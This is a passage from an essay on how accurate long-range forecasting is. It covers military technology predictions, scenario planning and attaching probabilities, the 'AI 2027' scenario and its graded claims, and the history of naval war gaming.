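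*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a short paper for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on what counts as accurate. This matches the three results from 2018, so the paper is probably restating them rather than testing the forecasts again.

### Whether and when

The results of a larger study were much less encouraging. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts about technology in general on nine features, such as method, horizon and type of technology. The study grew out of a project for the Pentagon. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and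 could check 1,055 of them.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010, for example, succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more did. The longer forecasts did worse even though they had wider margins, such as four and a half years either way for a 15-year forecast compared with about seven months for a two-year one. Wrong dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

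Only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extrapolating trends, were more accurate overall than expert judgement, but experts made the most forecasts that eventually came true. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert judgement is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when.

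That division makes sense. An engineer who has seen a working prototype has good reason to think that the finished machine will eventually exist, but may have little idea how long testing and funding will take. A trend shows how fast a technology is improving, and a moderate error in that rate moves the forecast date by only a couple of years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, though, because people can extrapolate only what they can measure, so they tend to use trends for things that change steadily and ask experts about everything else. The study compared forecasts that people had already made for other purposes, rather than giving both methods the same questions as an experiment would have.

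The 14 and 76 per cent figures differ partly because the two studies treat early arrivals differently. If someone in 1995 predicted a new kind of sensor by 2020, and a company started to sell it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct because the sensor existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because the sensor came fifteen years before the stated date and their rule allows seven and a half. Kott and Perconti point out that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14 per cent is mostly about horizons of eleven to twenty years. The higher figure is somewhat reassuring for a planner who needs to know what will exist, but the lower one is more relevant to a planner who has to sign a contract for a particular year.

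### Twenty-nine technologies

O'Hanlon wrote his 2000 book to dispute the idea that a military revolution was under way. Proponents of that idea argued that engines, armour and sensors were starting to improve as fast as computers. O'Hanlon used basic physics, the engineering literature and talks with experts at weapons laboratories to predict how far each of 29 types of technology would advance by 2020. He rated each predicted advance as moderate (an improvement of up to a few tens of per cent), high (roughly 50 to 100 per cent) or revolutionary (the technology would do important jobs that had been impossible before). He graded his predictions in 2018.

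| Prediction in 2000 | Number of technologies | O'Hanlon's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | Both correct |
| High | 8 | All wrong: 7 were only moderate, and robotics was revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 correct; radar and missiles advanced faster |

Physics limited most of the technologies that improved slowly. Visible light and radio waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 metres of water, so no new sensor was going to expose submarines throughout the oceans. Large warships still travel at about 30 knots, as they did a century ago. Car engines gained about a third in power for their size, much the same pace as before. Slow procurement also made forecasting easier. The F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class aircraft carrier were all in development by 2000, so anyone who asked the laboratories and armed services what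 they were working on could foresee much of the arsenal of 2020.

O'Hanlon gives himself an A-minus. His main claim was that most military technology would improve gradually, and in a companion paper that looks ahead to 2040 he maintains that only computers and robotics went through a revolution (O'Hanlon 2018). His individual predictions did less well. By his own verdicts, 19 of the 29 were correct, and all of his "high" ratings were wrong. Someone who predicted revolutionary progress in computers and moderate progress in everything else would have been right 26 times. That rule is easier to think of in hindsight, but Moore's law was already famous in 2000, and the rule requires no knowledge of engines, lasers or sonar.

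O'Hanlon learned more from his two large mistakes. First, he expected good progress in robotics, but he studied each technology separately and so underestimated the effect of combining small, cheap processors with better sensors and aircraft. The wars after September 2001 also gave the American armed forces urgent reasons to use drones. Second, he correctly predicted that computers would advance enormously, but did not foresee how vulnerable to hacking they would make the weapons that contained them. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most important change of the whole period, but his list of 29 technologies does not include it.

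The grades also depend on when O'Hanlon gave them. Writing in 2018, he could describe drones as important but confined to particular niches. By August 2026, according to *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026), O'Hanlon was discussing a "close fight revolution" in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Some of the technology behind it existed well before 2020, but armies had not yet used it against each other on that scale.

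### How the scoring flatters the forecasters

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead and found very little. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) lists several problems that recur in the published studies, including the studies by Kott and Perconti, Albright, and Fye and colleagues.

Vague wording is the most basic problem. Gordon and Helmer's participants predicted in 1964 that a central store of data with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser asks whether that means access for thousands of people, millions or billions, since each reading gives a different decade in the history of the internet. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to judge. (It had about 6.1 billion.)

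Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were too vague to assess. This was reasonable, but people who write precise forecasts may also think more carefully about them, so the remaining forecasts could be better than average. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications from the forecasts they kept. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to say that it would be available by 2020. O'Hanlon's book discussed its uncertainties at length, and the study had to ignore that discussion.

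The forecasts included no probabilities, so we cannot tell how well calibrated the forecasters were. Taken literally, each of the 81 statements expresses certainty. If we treat the average score as a 76 per cent success rate, certainty about every statement would give a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time. Giving every statement a 76 per cent chance would score about 0.18. The same forecasts could therefore be nearly worthless or fairly useful, depending on how confident the forecasters were.

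Hindsight also affects the scoring. An assessor who has seen modern drones can easily read them into a vague sentence from 1996. Kott and Perconti admit that their assessors had to make partly subjective guesses about what the forecasters meant. They argue that the assessors worked independently and agreed surprisingly well, and that it is easier to judge whether a system exists than how much difference it has made. The point about existence is a good one, but the agreement is less reassuring, because all the assessors knew how things had turned out and could have shared a bias despite working independently.

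They disagreed about some forecasts, including one that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, which let it take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Most gave that forecast only half marks. The American V-22 Osprey works this way and has been in service since 2007, but it mainly carries troops and cargo, so the score depended on whether it counted as a combat aircraft. The V-22 first flew in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared.

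Another weakness is the lack of a baseline. A success rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. One of the 81 statements was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, which was an unsurprising forecast in 2000. It would be useful to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, for example that anything with a working prototype in the 1990s would be ready by 2020 and nothing else would. Nobody seems to have tried this on the 81 statements. Analysts for the Pentagon project did compare their forecasts with random guesses, and New Space Economy reports that six of the eight methods did better. Muehlhauser does not find the model of random guessing convincing, and beating random guesses is a low standard in any case. O'Hanlon's predictions would probably have beaten them too, but they did worse than a simple rule.

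The choice of forecasts matters just as much. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the statements in Kott and Perconti's study, more than any other source, so their study and his retrospective partly assess the same book. The study's five sources did not include *Joint Vision 2020*, the Pentagon's official blueprint, published in 2000. *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, a hostile opinion article in The American Conservative, called it "naive, shortsighted, and self-indulgent". The blueprint may have contained too few specific claims about technology to qualify, but generals and officials probably paid more attention to it than to a thriller that was included.

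Forecasts by people who are asking for money may be less accurate than any of these. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the Pentagon's optimism to wishful thinking, a "can-do" culture, competition between the armed services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funds. Fye and colleagues found no general tendency to predict technology too early, but the forecasts they studied came from universities and industry as well as government. A study of published forecasts cannot show how reliable a programme manager's schedule for a particular weapon is.

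Kott and Perconti address the problem of selection by combining several forecasters, so that one exceptionally good or bad writer does not decide the result. Their list shows why this helps. O'Hanlon was sceptical about laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, while others were hopeful. He missed the danger of hacking, but Peters and the think-tank report both predicted computer viruses that could attack an enemy's machines over a network. Someone who had read all five sources in 2000 would have seen that warning, although nothing would have marked it as more important than the other eighty statements.

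### The technologies nobody listed

Even a perfect accuracy score doesn't measure how many technologies the forecasters failed to mention. Suppose a panel makes ten predictions and eight come true, but forty other important technologies appear that it didn't predict. The panel was right 80 per cent of the time but foresaw only 8 of the 48 technologies that arrived. Kott and Perconti measured only how many of the predictions came true. They acknowledge this, call a failure to foresee a technology just as serious as a false prediction, and leave the study of such failures to future research.

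Omissions are hard to measure because someone has to decide which technologies were important enough to belong on the list, but examples are easy to find. None of the 81 statements predicted that a private company would sell broadband from a huge fleet of small satellites. SpaceX began public trials of such a service in 2020, the year the forecasts were about, and Ukraine's army has depended on it since 2022.

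How much this matters depends on who is using the forecast. A laboratory director wants to avoid wasting money on dead ends, so it helps that 72 of the 81 statements pointed towards productive research. Kott has argued in War on the Rocks that decisions about military technology can and should rely on "persistent, disciplined, quantitative" forecasting, and the evidence supports him when it comes to choosing research projects. But someone who wants to know whether a rival could gain a sudden advantage has to worry about the forty technologies that nobody listed.

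### What a 76 per cent success rate is worth

The evidence supports confidence only in fairly narrow forecasts. If well-informed people today describe a specific military technology and laboratories are already working on it, a working version will probably exist somewhere in twenty years, particularly if the technology gathers or processes information. This contradicts the common view that nobody can say anything about technology so far ahead.

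The 76 per cent figure is an average over statements that Kott and Perconti selected and reworded, some of them very easy to get right, and the averages for different types of technology ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. A new forecast therefore does not necessarily have a 76 per cent chance of coming true. The figure is also little guide to the accuracy of dates, which long-range forecasters have usually got wrong. And because Kott and Perconti deliberately separated engineering from politics, a high score is no evidence about how many weapons an army will buy, how well it will use them or who will win.

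AI belongs to the type of technology that forecasters have predicted best. But if Albright is right, they did well because computers improved at a steady rate for decades. In that case, AI forecasters can expect the same success only for abilities that have also improved steadily. O'Hanlon had a steady trend to work from in 2000 and correctly predicted a revolution in computers, but he was still surprised by what people did with them.

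## What are scenarios good for, and can they carry probabilities?

O'Hanlon underestimated drones because he studied each technology separately. Scenario writers start with the technologies in combination and describe a whole situation, including its politics and the order of events. That helps planners prepare, but it can mislead them about what is likely. A detailed story is easier to believe than a bare claim, even though every added detail makes the story less probable.

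### How defence planners build scenarios

Herman Kahn wrote exploratory scenarios. He started with a crisis, gave one side a plausible move, asked how the other might reply, and went on until the story reached a decision that nobody had thought about, such as how to offer a ceasefire after the first nuclear weapons had exploded. In *On Escalation* (1965) he arranged the possible moves on a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war.

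Planners use fixed scenarios to decide how large the armed forces should be. They specify the enemy, the place, the warning time and the objective, then calculate what forces it would take to win. The Pentagon's Bottom-Up Review of 1993 assumed that Iraq would invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and that North Korea would invade South Korea at nearly the same time. It estimated that each war would take four or five army divisions and ten air force fighter wings, so the Pentagon planned for ten active divisions and twenty wings.

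Planners use sets of alternative futures when they don't know what kind of world their forces will work in. They choose drivers that are both important and hard to predict, such as economic growth or relations with China, and give each a high and a low value. Two drivers give four possible worlds, and the planners write a history that leads to each one. Six drivers would give 2⁶ = 64 worlds, too many for a workshop, so they pick a few that differ widely. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes such a set for the US Coast Guard. The researchers varied climate change, technology, competition with China, the American economy, pandemics and international cooperation over shared resources such as fisheries. Teams then worked out how the Coast Guard might respond in each world.

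### Planning for one or two wars

A fixed scenario gives everyone in a defence ministry the same yardstick. Without one, each service can justify its budget with whatever war suits it best. The two-war standard also had a sound strategic purpose, since a country that can fight only one war gives a second enemy an opportunity as soon as the first war starts.

The United States did fight two wars at once, in Afghanistan and Iraq. The 1993 planners had correctly named Iraq, but they had prepared for a war with a clear end, in which Iraq invaded its neighbours. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents for years. An army sized to win two short wars had too few soldiers to rotate through two long ones, and in 2007 the Pentagon extended army tours from 12 months to 15. McNamara's planners had made a similar mistake in the 1960s with their single Soviet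 scenario.

Fixed scenarios also outlast the reasons for them. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years, which proved correct. In 1928, at Winston Churchill's urging, the government made the ten-year period restart every day. The assumption was still correct then, because war was eleven years away, but from September 1929 it was false. It kept renewing automatically, without anyone having to re-examine it, until the government dropped it in 1932. If Andrew Marshall was right about how military services protect their budgets, a scenario that justifies a service's size will be even harder to retire than one that saves the treasury money.

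### Do scenario exercises change decisions?

The U.S. Coast Guard, an armed service, offers some of the best evidence because it has run scenario exercises since 1998, first under the name Long View and since 2003 as Evergreen. Scoblic's *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* examines how the programme took root, how it survived and whether it influenced strategy. In a 2020 article for Harvard Business Review, he described how Long View's participants worked through five future worlds, including one in which terrorists struck close to home. They concluded that the Coast Guard would need to identify and track every vessel approaching the United States, so the service already had this idea to build on after September 11, 2001. The example is persuasive evidence that scenarios can help an organisation prepare, but any coast guard would have wanted better tracking after the attacks, and nobody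 knows how much time the exercise saved.

In an interview with The Business of Government, Evergreen's manager also credited the programme with identifying cyber security early as a strategic need. But CNAS (2022) quotes a RAND finding from 2020 that the U.S. Coast Guard's strategy and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to any structured foresight work. A Coast Guard review also reports that feeding polished strategy statements into the organisation failed more often than it succeeded.

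These accounts can all be true if the exercises change the people who take part more than they change official plans. An officer who has spent days in an imagined future may recognise a problem years later without leaving any trace in a document that RAND could find, which would make the benefit very hard to prove. The Coast Guard tries to connect the exercises to decisions by running them in a four-year cycle. Each new commandant can choose the next set of scenarios, according to Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen*. The programme was still producing reports in August 2025, and Shapiro's *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (2025) lists their subjects as space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war. Its survival shows that successive commandants found it worth keeping, but a changed budget would be stronger evidence that it influences decisions.

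Experimental evidence is clearer but narrower. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had transport planners judge long-range investments before and after working through scenarios. The planners became more favourable to an investment if it did well in the scenario they had just studied, and more inclined to choose flexible options. They did not become less confident in their judgements. So scenarios can change decisions, but a person who studies only one may simply move towards the options that do well in it.

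There is less evidence that scenarios make people better forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that experts who described several possible futures for a country in detail came to find each one more likely, so their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. The Good Judgment Project later compared two kinds of training, each taking less than an hour a year. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, some volunteers learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios, including best and worst cases. The probability training improved accuracy more.

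### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical answer was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The forecasters gave the combination a higher probability because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

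Longer stories make the error larger. Imagine a scenario with five steps, each of which has an 80 per cent chance if all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| A company automates most of its programming | 80% |
| Its research speeds up greatly | 64% |
| A rival state steals its best model | 51% |
| The government takes control of the company | 41% |
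| The two states agree to limit AI | 33% |

The calculation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33. A reader who checks each step against the one before it will find the story convincing, yet it is twice as likely to fail as to come true. With ten such steps, its chance would be 11 per cent.

Critics of a scenario can misuse this arithmetic too. The 80 per cent figures have to be conditional on the earlier steps. If each event had an 80 per cent chance overall, the chance of all five could be as high as 80 per cent, if they always happened together, or as low as zero. The 33 per cent is also the probability of only one route to the important outcome, and there may be many others. If the spies in this story fail, the company still has its model, and the two governments may still reach an agreement.

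### Attaching probabilities

Many scenario planners refuse to give probabilities, because an official who sees 50 per cent beside one future and 10 per cent beside another will prepare for the first and ignore the second. That danger is real, but officials have to divide a limited budget between futures, and any division implies a view about which ones matter most. Without stated probabilities, nobody else can examine that view. A sensible compromise is to assign a probability to a broad class of futures, such as "AI does most AI research by 2028", and use the detailed scenario only to illustrate that class.

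Even then, no one can check a probability for 2045 until 2045. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A better crystal ball*, proposed a way round this. Planners write several scenarios, then work backwards from each to a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would differ between scenarios. Forecasters give probabilities for those questions, and as the questions resolve, planners can see which scenario the world is moving towards. Defence planners already have half of this method. In War on the Rocks, Jensen and Hollenbeck recommend a "running estimate" of the future that staff revise whenever experiments or events give them new information.

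Someone still has to find questions worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to find them systematically for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would change it and said by how much. Their answers form a tree that branches on whether each event happens. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to estimate how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of extinction.

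The measure they used to compare questions is the value of information, or how much an answer can be expected to change a forecast. A simple version is

expected change = P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|

where U is the distant outcome, C is the earlier event, and P(U | C) is the probability of the outcome if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives U a 5 per cent chance. One possible event would raise that to 50 per cent, but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening. Another would raise it only to 8 per cent, but has a 40 per cent chance. The expected change is about 0.9 percentage points for the dramatic event and 2.4 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary one makes the better question.

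McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the 10 popular ones, and among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Even their best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond ineffectively, would remove only about 6 per cent of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The best popular question would remove 0.3 per cent. These numbers are rough because they come from eight forecasters who spent no more than a minute on each question. They also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions resolve.

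### How one answer moves belief between two scenarios

Bayes' theorem shows how far a resolved question should shift a forecast. An analyst might consider two scenarios that together cover every possibility. In the fast one, AI systems can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2027. In the slow one they cannot, perhaps because investors lose patience, as they do in one scenario in *Advanced AI*, a set published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The analyst gives the fast scenario a 30 per cent chance, then asks whether an outside assessor will find, before the end of 2026, that AI has made a leading company's progress at least 1.5 times as fast. The analyst thinks "yes" has a 60 per cent chance in the fast scenario and a 15 per cent chance in the slow one.

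| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the answer | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of "yes" in that world | 60% | 15% |
| The two multiplied | 0.18 | 0.105 |
| Belief after "yes" | 63% | 37% |
| Belief after "no" | 17% | 83% |

The 63 per cent is 0.18 divided by the total of 0.285. The ratio of 60 to 15 determines how much the odds change. Because the answer is four times as likely in one world as in the other, it multiplies the odds by four, from 3:7 to 12:7.

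A cluster of questions needs more care because the questions are often related. Suppose the analyst also asks whether AI companies' revenue will double, and again thinks "yes" is four times as likely in the fast world. Multiplying by four again would raise the fast scenario's probability to 87 per cent. But if better models explain both the faster research and the higher revenue, this partly counts the same evidence twice. The analyst should also write down the 60 and 15 per cent before learning the answer, since it is easy to decide afterwards that one had expected it.

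### How the "AI 2027" scenario was made

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, was published on 3 April 2025 and combines a detailed story with claims that people can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a scenario in 2021 that anticipated American controls on chip exports, among other things. The *AI 2027* team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on. The team's stated goal was predictive accuracy, whereas Kahn meant his scenarios to provoke thought.

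The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Unreliable AI agents appear in 2025. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would without them, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge its country's AI research. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In Scott Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by early 2028. *AI 2027* says that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where it could extend existing trends, and that the changes of 2027 might easily come five times faster or slower.

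Many readers of *AI 2027* took 2027 as the date the writers expected. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but not decades before it. Eli Lifland said in an interview that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

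### How its dated claims stand

The writers have graded themselves twice, and enough of 2026 has passed to check most of what they said about it.

| Claim | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
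| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | Mid-2025 |
| China's best models behind America's | About 6 months in mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | From mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Speed-up of research from AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026, for algorithms alone | Perhaps 1.7 times by autumn 2026, for all AI progress |

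*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) used the scenario's numerical predictions to estimate that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If the scenario had a measure rising by ten points in a period and it rose by five, that counted as 50 per cent. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown nearly on schedule, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. At that pace, something due 24 months after publication would arrive after 32. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) rescored the scenario at 70 to 90 per cent, partly because it dropped some old predictions.

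Summarizing the scenario's accuracy as a single speed also hides which kinds of claims were wrong. The technical claims were mostly late or nearly right. The AI Futures Project called the section on China a miss, and the scenario put too large a gap between the American companies. Both matter a great deal to a story about a race. Older military forecasts were likewise more accurate about what technology could do than about how rivals would behave. The Pentagon, however, signed contracts with OpenAI and three other companies more than a year earlier than the scenario predicted.

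These writers grade their own predictions, which is a weakness, though they publish their calculations. An independent *AI 2027 Tracker* follows the claims and lists the evidence against each. Forecasters outside the project have become more sympathetic. A FutureSearch team that studied the scenario's models in 2025 expected slower progress, but wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions had come worryingly close.

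### Criticisms and revisions

The most damaging early criticism concerned the mathematics behind the dates. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal examined a model in which the length of the programming tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The model therefore predicts that AI will be able to complete tasks of any length within four years, almost regardless of what it can do today. The writers had also given some weight to ordinary exponential growth, and had reasons to expect doublings to speed up. But they accepted several of the criticisms, acknowledged an error in one published graph, and later replaced the model.

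Their forecasts have since moved a long way, first later, through 2025, and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected that in 2027 there would be a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

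The main cause of that revision was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7), which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model.

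An analyst who sees an event that the model gave a 4 per cent chance should doubt both the model and the measurement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

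Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects that Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress even if AI helped them no more than before. Tadepalli also questions informal polls in which staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. If AI really made researchers seven times faster, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research is not in itself evidence that AI will soon master work outside research, where useful data may be much harder to collect.

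These objections would shrink the update in the Bayesian example. If a noisy measurement would produce a "yes" 40 per cent of the time even in the slow world, a "yes" is only one and a half times as likely in the fast one, and belief in the fast scenario should rise from 30 to 39 per cent rather than to 63. METR's finding justifies moving forecasts somewhat earlier, but it does not clearly justify moving several of them by a year or more at once. The doubts about data outside AI research apply most strongly to the forecast for all white-collar work.

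### A government set without probabilities

In October 2023 the British Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which contains five scenarios for 2030. Its officials built the scenarios by combining five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The scenarios have names such as "AI Wild West" and "AI Disappoints", and the officials did not assign probabilities to any of them.

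The British set is better than "AI 2027" for testing a policy. An official can ask whether a proposed AI safety rule would still work if a few companies controlled the best models, or if anyone could download them. The two endings of "AI 2027" share most of their history, so a policy might work in both and still fail in a world where progress stalls.

But "AI 2027" is far easier to learn from. Its writers could see within a year that they had misjudged China and the gap between American companies. A survey with short-term questions, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, also helps to check the scenario's view of the future. Forecasters in that survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 per cent at the end of 2025, but it was 81, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The British scenarios have no dates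 before 2030 and no forecasting questions attached, so officials using them today must decide for themselves which of the five worlds are still possible.

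## What can war games show about competition over AI?

Whoever writes a scenario decides what every side does, so the rivals never do anything the writer hasn't thought of. In a war game, other people play the rivals and can surprise the writer. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games at RAND around 1960, thought this was the main reason to play them, because nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them.

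### How a war game runs

Designers start with a question, such as what the United States would do if someone stole its best AI model. They divide the players into teams, usually Blue for their own side and Red for the rival, and a control team runs the game. Each team gets a briefing on its aims and resources that includes only the information it would have in real life. A turn may represent a day or a year. In each turn, the teams choose their moves, often in secret and at the same time, and the control team then decides what happens, a step called adjudication.

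In a seminar game, experts on the control team discuss the moves and judge the result, while in a rule-based game they use tables and dice. Suppose the Red team tries to steal an AI model and the rules give it a 30 per cent chance. The controllers roll a ten-sided die, and Red succeeds on a 1, 2 or 3. If it succeeds, they tell Red that it has the model, but tell the Blue team only that someone broke into a company's network. Blue then has to respond without knowing who did it or what they took. The 30 per cent is the designer's guess, and the rest of the game depends on it. Controllers in a seminar game make similar guesses but don't write them down.

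In the debrief, players explain what they believed and why they acted as they did. Blue may find out that Red mistook its warning for the start of an attack. Players may also discover an option that nobody had planned for, or a conflict within one side, such as between a company that wants to release a model and a government that wants to keep it secret.

A single run of a war game provides almost no information about probability. If a game is played once and ends in nuclear war, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for how often it would end that way is 2.5 to 100 per cent. More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post, describes a game about a war between the United States and China that its designers ran 15 times. Three runs, or 20 per cent, ended in general nuclear war, but the interval is still about 4 to 48 per cent.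 A thousand runs would narrow it a great deal, but they would only measure how often this game ends in nuclear war. The 20 per cent is not an estimate for a real war, because the designers wanted to find out which conditions make nuclear use more likely, and they left out ethics and wider politics.

### Newport between the wars

Between the two world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played more than 300 games. Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* reports that about half dealt with strategy across a whole theatre of war, and that all but nine of those concerned a war with Japan. Students moved miniature ships over large maps while umpires worked out the damage from charts and tables. Sometimes the directors made the teams swap sides and carry out each other's plans. The navy tried ideas from the games in its exercises at sea and sent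 the results back to Newport, where the college could use them to correct the games' rules.

Many officers had assumed that the larger American fleet would easily beat Japan's. CIMSEC's *Being "Red"* reports that by the early 1930s the games had shown that the Americans might well lose. The naval analyst Norman Friedman writes in a Hoover Institution essay that comments on the college's month-long "Big Game" of 1933 caused the navy to revise its plan for a Pacific war into the one it carried out ten years later. His book *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the fleet that won.

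Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded that fleet, told the college in 1960 that nothing in the war had been a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Sea History (2020) points out that he was playing to his audience. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, considers the remark part of a myth. She writes that the navy's leaders often dismissed the games, which influenced the navy mainly through officers who had played them as students. Jon Scott Logel, who teaches at the college, likewise argues in a Hoover Institution essay that the games succeeded by building "habits of mind" rather than by predicting events.

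This is probably right, but it makes the benefit hard to measure. Nearly all the admirals of the Pacific war had studied at Newport, so anything the college taught them would have got some of the credit for winning. Students had also spent twenty years practising against Japan, the enemy they ended up fighting, and would have been less well prepared for a war with someone else.

The Japanese navy also used war games to rehearse its 1942 attack on Midway. The umpires ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers, but Admiral Matome Ugaki, who directed the games, reduced this to one and let the other fight on. Wong reports that Peter Perla, a historian of war games, partly defends Ugaki. The umpires may have been too harsh, because land-based B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese carriers several times in the actual battle without scoring a hit. Perla thinks it was a worse mistake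 to ignore the question of what would happen if American carriers were waiting to the north, which the game had raised. American carriers were waiting there, and Japan lost four of its own. The officer who played the Americans may have added to the false confidence, because a Japanese planner said after the war that the officer had not behaved like an American commander.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

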